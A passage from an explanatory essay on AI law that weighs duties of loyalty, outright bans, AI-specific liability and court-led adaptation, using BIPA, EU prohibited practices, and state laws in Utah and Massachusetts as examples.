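If they are right, the law can spare claimants from proving harm without setting a fixed rule. A duty of loyalty is a standard, but like BIPA it treats the breach itself as the wrong. That is attractive for companion chatbots, where a company may profit from keeping a lonely teenager talking. Hartzog and colleagues would start with a general duty and then add specific rules for the worst situations, as the law on trustees does. The general duty would take a lot of work to apply at first, since a court would have to decide what is in a user's best interests. It also depends on an existing relationship, so it wouldn't cover a company that scans a passer-by or a man who clones a stranger's voice.

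### Should AI have its own laws?

Hartzog and colleagues make the strongest case for outright prohibitions. They call transparency, bias reduction, ethics codes and individual control "half measures" that are useful but do not stop a company from deploying something dangerous. Their main evidence is face recognition, where lawmakers and companies responded with ethical principles, bias testing and consent while other companies copied every face they could find on the web. By the time a legislature acts, an industry may depend on the practice. A mild law can even make things worse by making the practice seem legitimate, and they suspect Maryland's recent law on police use of face recognition has had this effect.

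Hartzog and colleagues' argument also counts against part of BIPA. If individual control does not work, a rule that lets a company scan anyone who signs a form is close to a half measure. The EU's ban on emotion recognition at work and BIPA's ban on selling scans fit their position better, since neither depends on consent. They also concede that rules about particular technologies can go out of date, so they want flexible duties alongside the bans.

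In *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, Lyons (2025) objects to singling out AI at all. A job applicant rejected because of his race suffers the same harm whether a biased supervisor, a faulty spreadsheet or an algorithm caused it. Extra liability for algorithms pushes employers back to human supervisors, who are harder to test and correct. It also favours large companies. If an annual audit costs $50,000, a firm that hires ten people a year pays $5,000 per hire, while one that hires 10,000 pays $5. Lyons prefers the approaches of Utah, where a company cannot excuse a violation of consumer law by blaming its AI, and Massachusetts, whose attorney general has explained how existing laws apply to AI.

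Lyons is largely right about hiring, because discrimination law already covers the outcome and a fixed rule can add little except notice. The argument is weaker where AI changes the scale of an activity. Software that scores an employee's face all day and stores the results does something different from a manager who notices that she looks unhappy. Making a convincing fake nude once took skill and hours of work, but Grok made sexualised pictures by the million. Lyons doesn't avoid AI-specific rules entirely either, since Utah also requires companies to disclose when consumers are dealing with generative AI, and that fixed rule applies whether or not anyone is harmed. Lyons accepts that legislators should fix any gap in the law that AI exposes. They can often do that without mentioning AI, as England did with an offence that covers any fake intimate image that looks like a photograph, however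 it was made.

Dickinson objects to the timing of fixed rules, arguing that legislators cannot know how a technology will develop, that the largest companies will help write the rules, and that the rules are hard to repeal once passed. Courts see real disputes with known facts and can adapt old principles one case at a time. People should therefore be free to innovate until someone shows that an innovation has caused harm. This argument is most persuasive for AI therapy and companion chatbots, because nobody yet has good evidence on how many people they help or hurt. BIPA's history also supports it, because Illinois took 16 years to correct the clause that exposed White Castle to a possible $17 billion in damages.

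But courts can develop the law only if somebody brings a case they will hear. Dickinson's main examples are false statements by chatbots, crashes of self-driving cars and websites that trick people into paying, which all involve losses that courts have long recognised. Someone whose face a shop secretly scanned has no such loss, so her case ends before a judge can adapt the law, and so does the next person's. Courts can also be slow. The Supreme Court took 35 years to settle what the 1986 hacking law meant by exceeding authorised access.

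Europe's list of prohibited practices shows that legislators can update fixed rules. The 2026 amendment expanded the list from eight practices to ten, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, another online guide. During the negotiations, Finland's government complained that adding prohibited practices reduced predictability, in comments that the Council of the EU (2026) circulated. Finland had a point about the process, but a ban on nudification software does little to reduce predictability for companies that have never sold it.

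In *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, Mei and Sag (2025) warn American legislators not to assume that the EU's list of bans is right because Europe presents it as a matter of fundamental rights. They argue that European AI law grew out of the continent's need to manage risk and keep a union of states stable, and that anyone who wants to transplant it needs evidence that it will work elsewhere. The case against reading workers' emotions transfers better than most, because it depends on the weak position of employees, which is at least as weak in the United States as in Europe. The EU relies mainly on public authorities to enforce its bans, so a state that copied one without funding an agency would need to let workers sue and set the damages for each violation.
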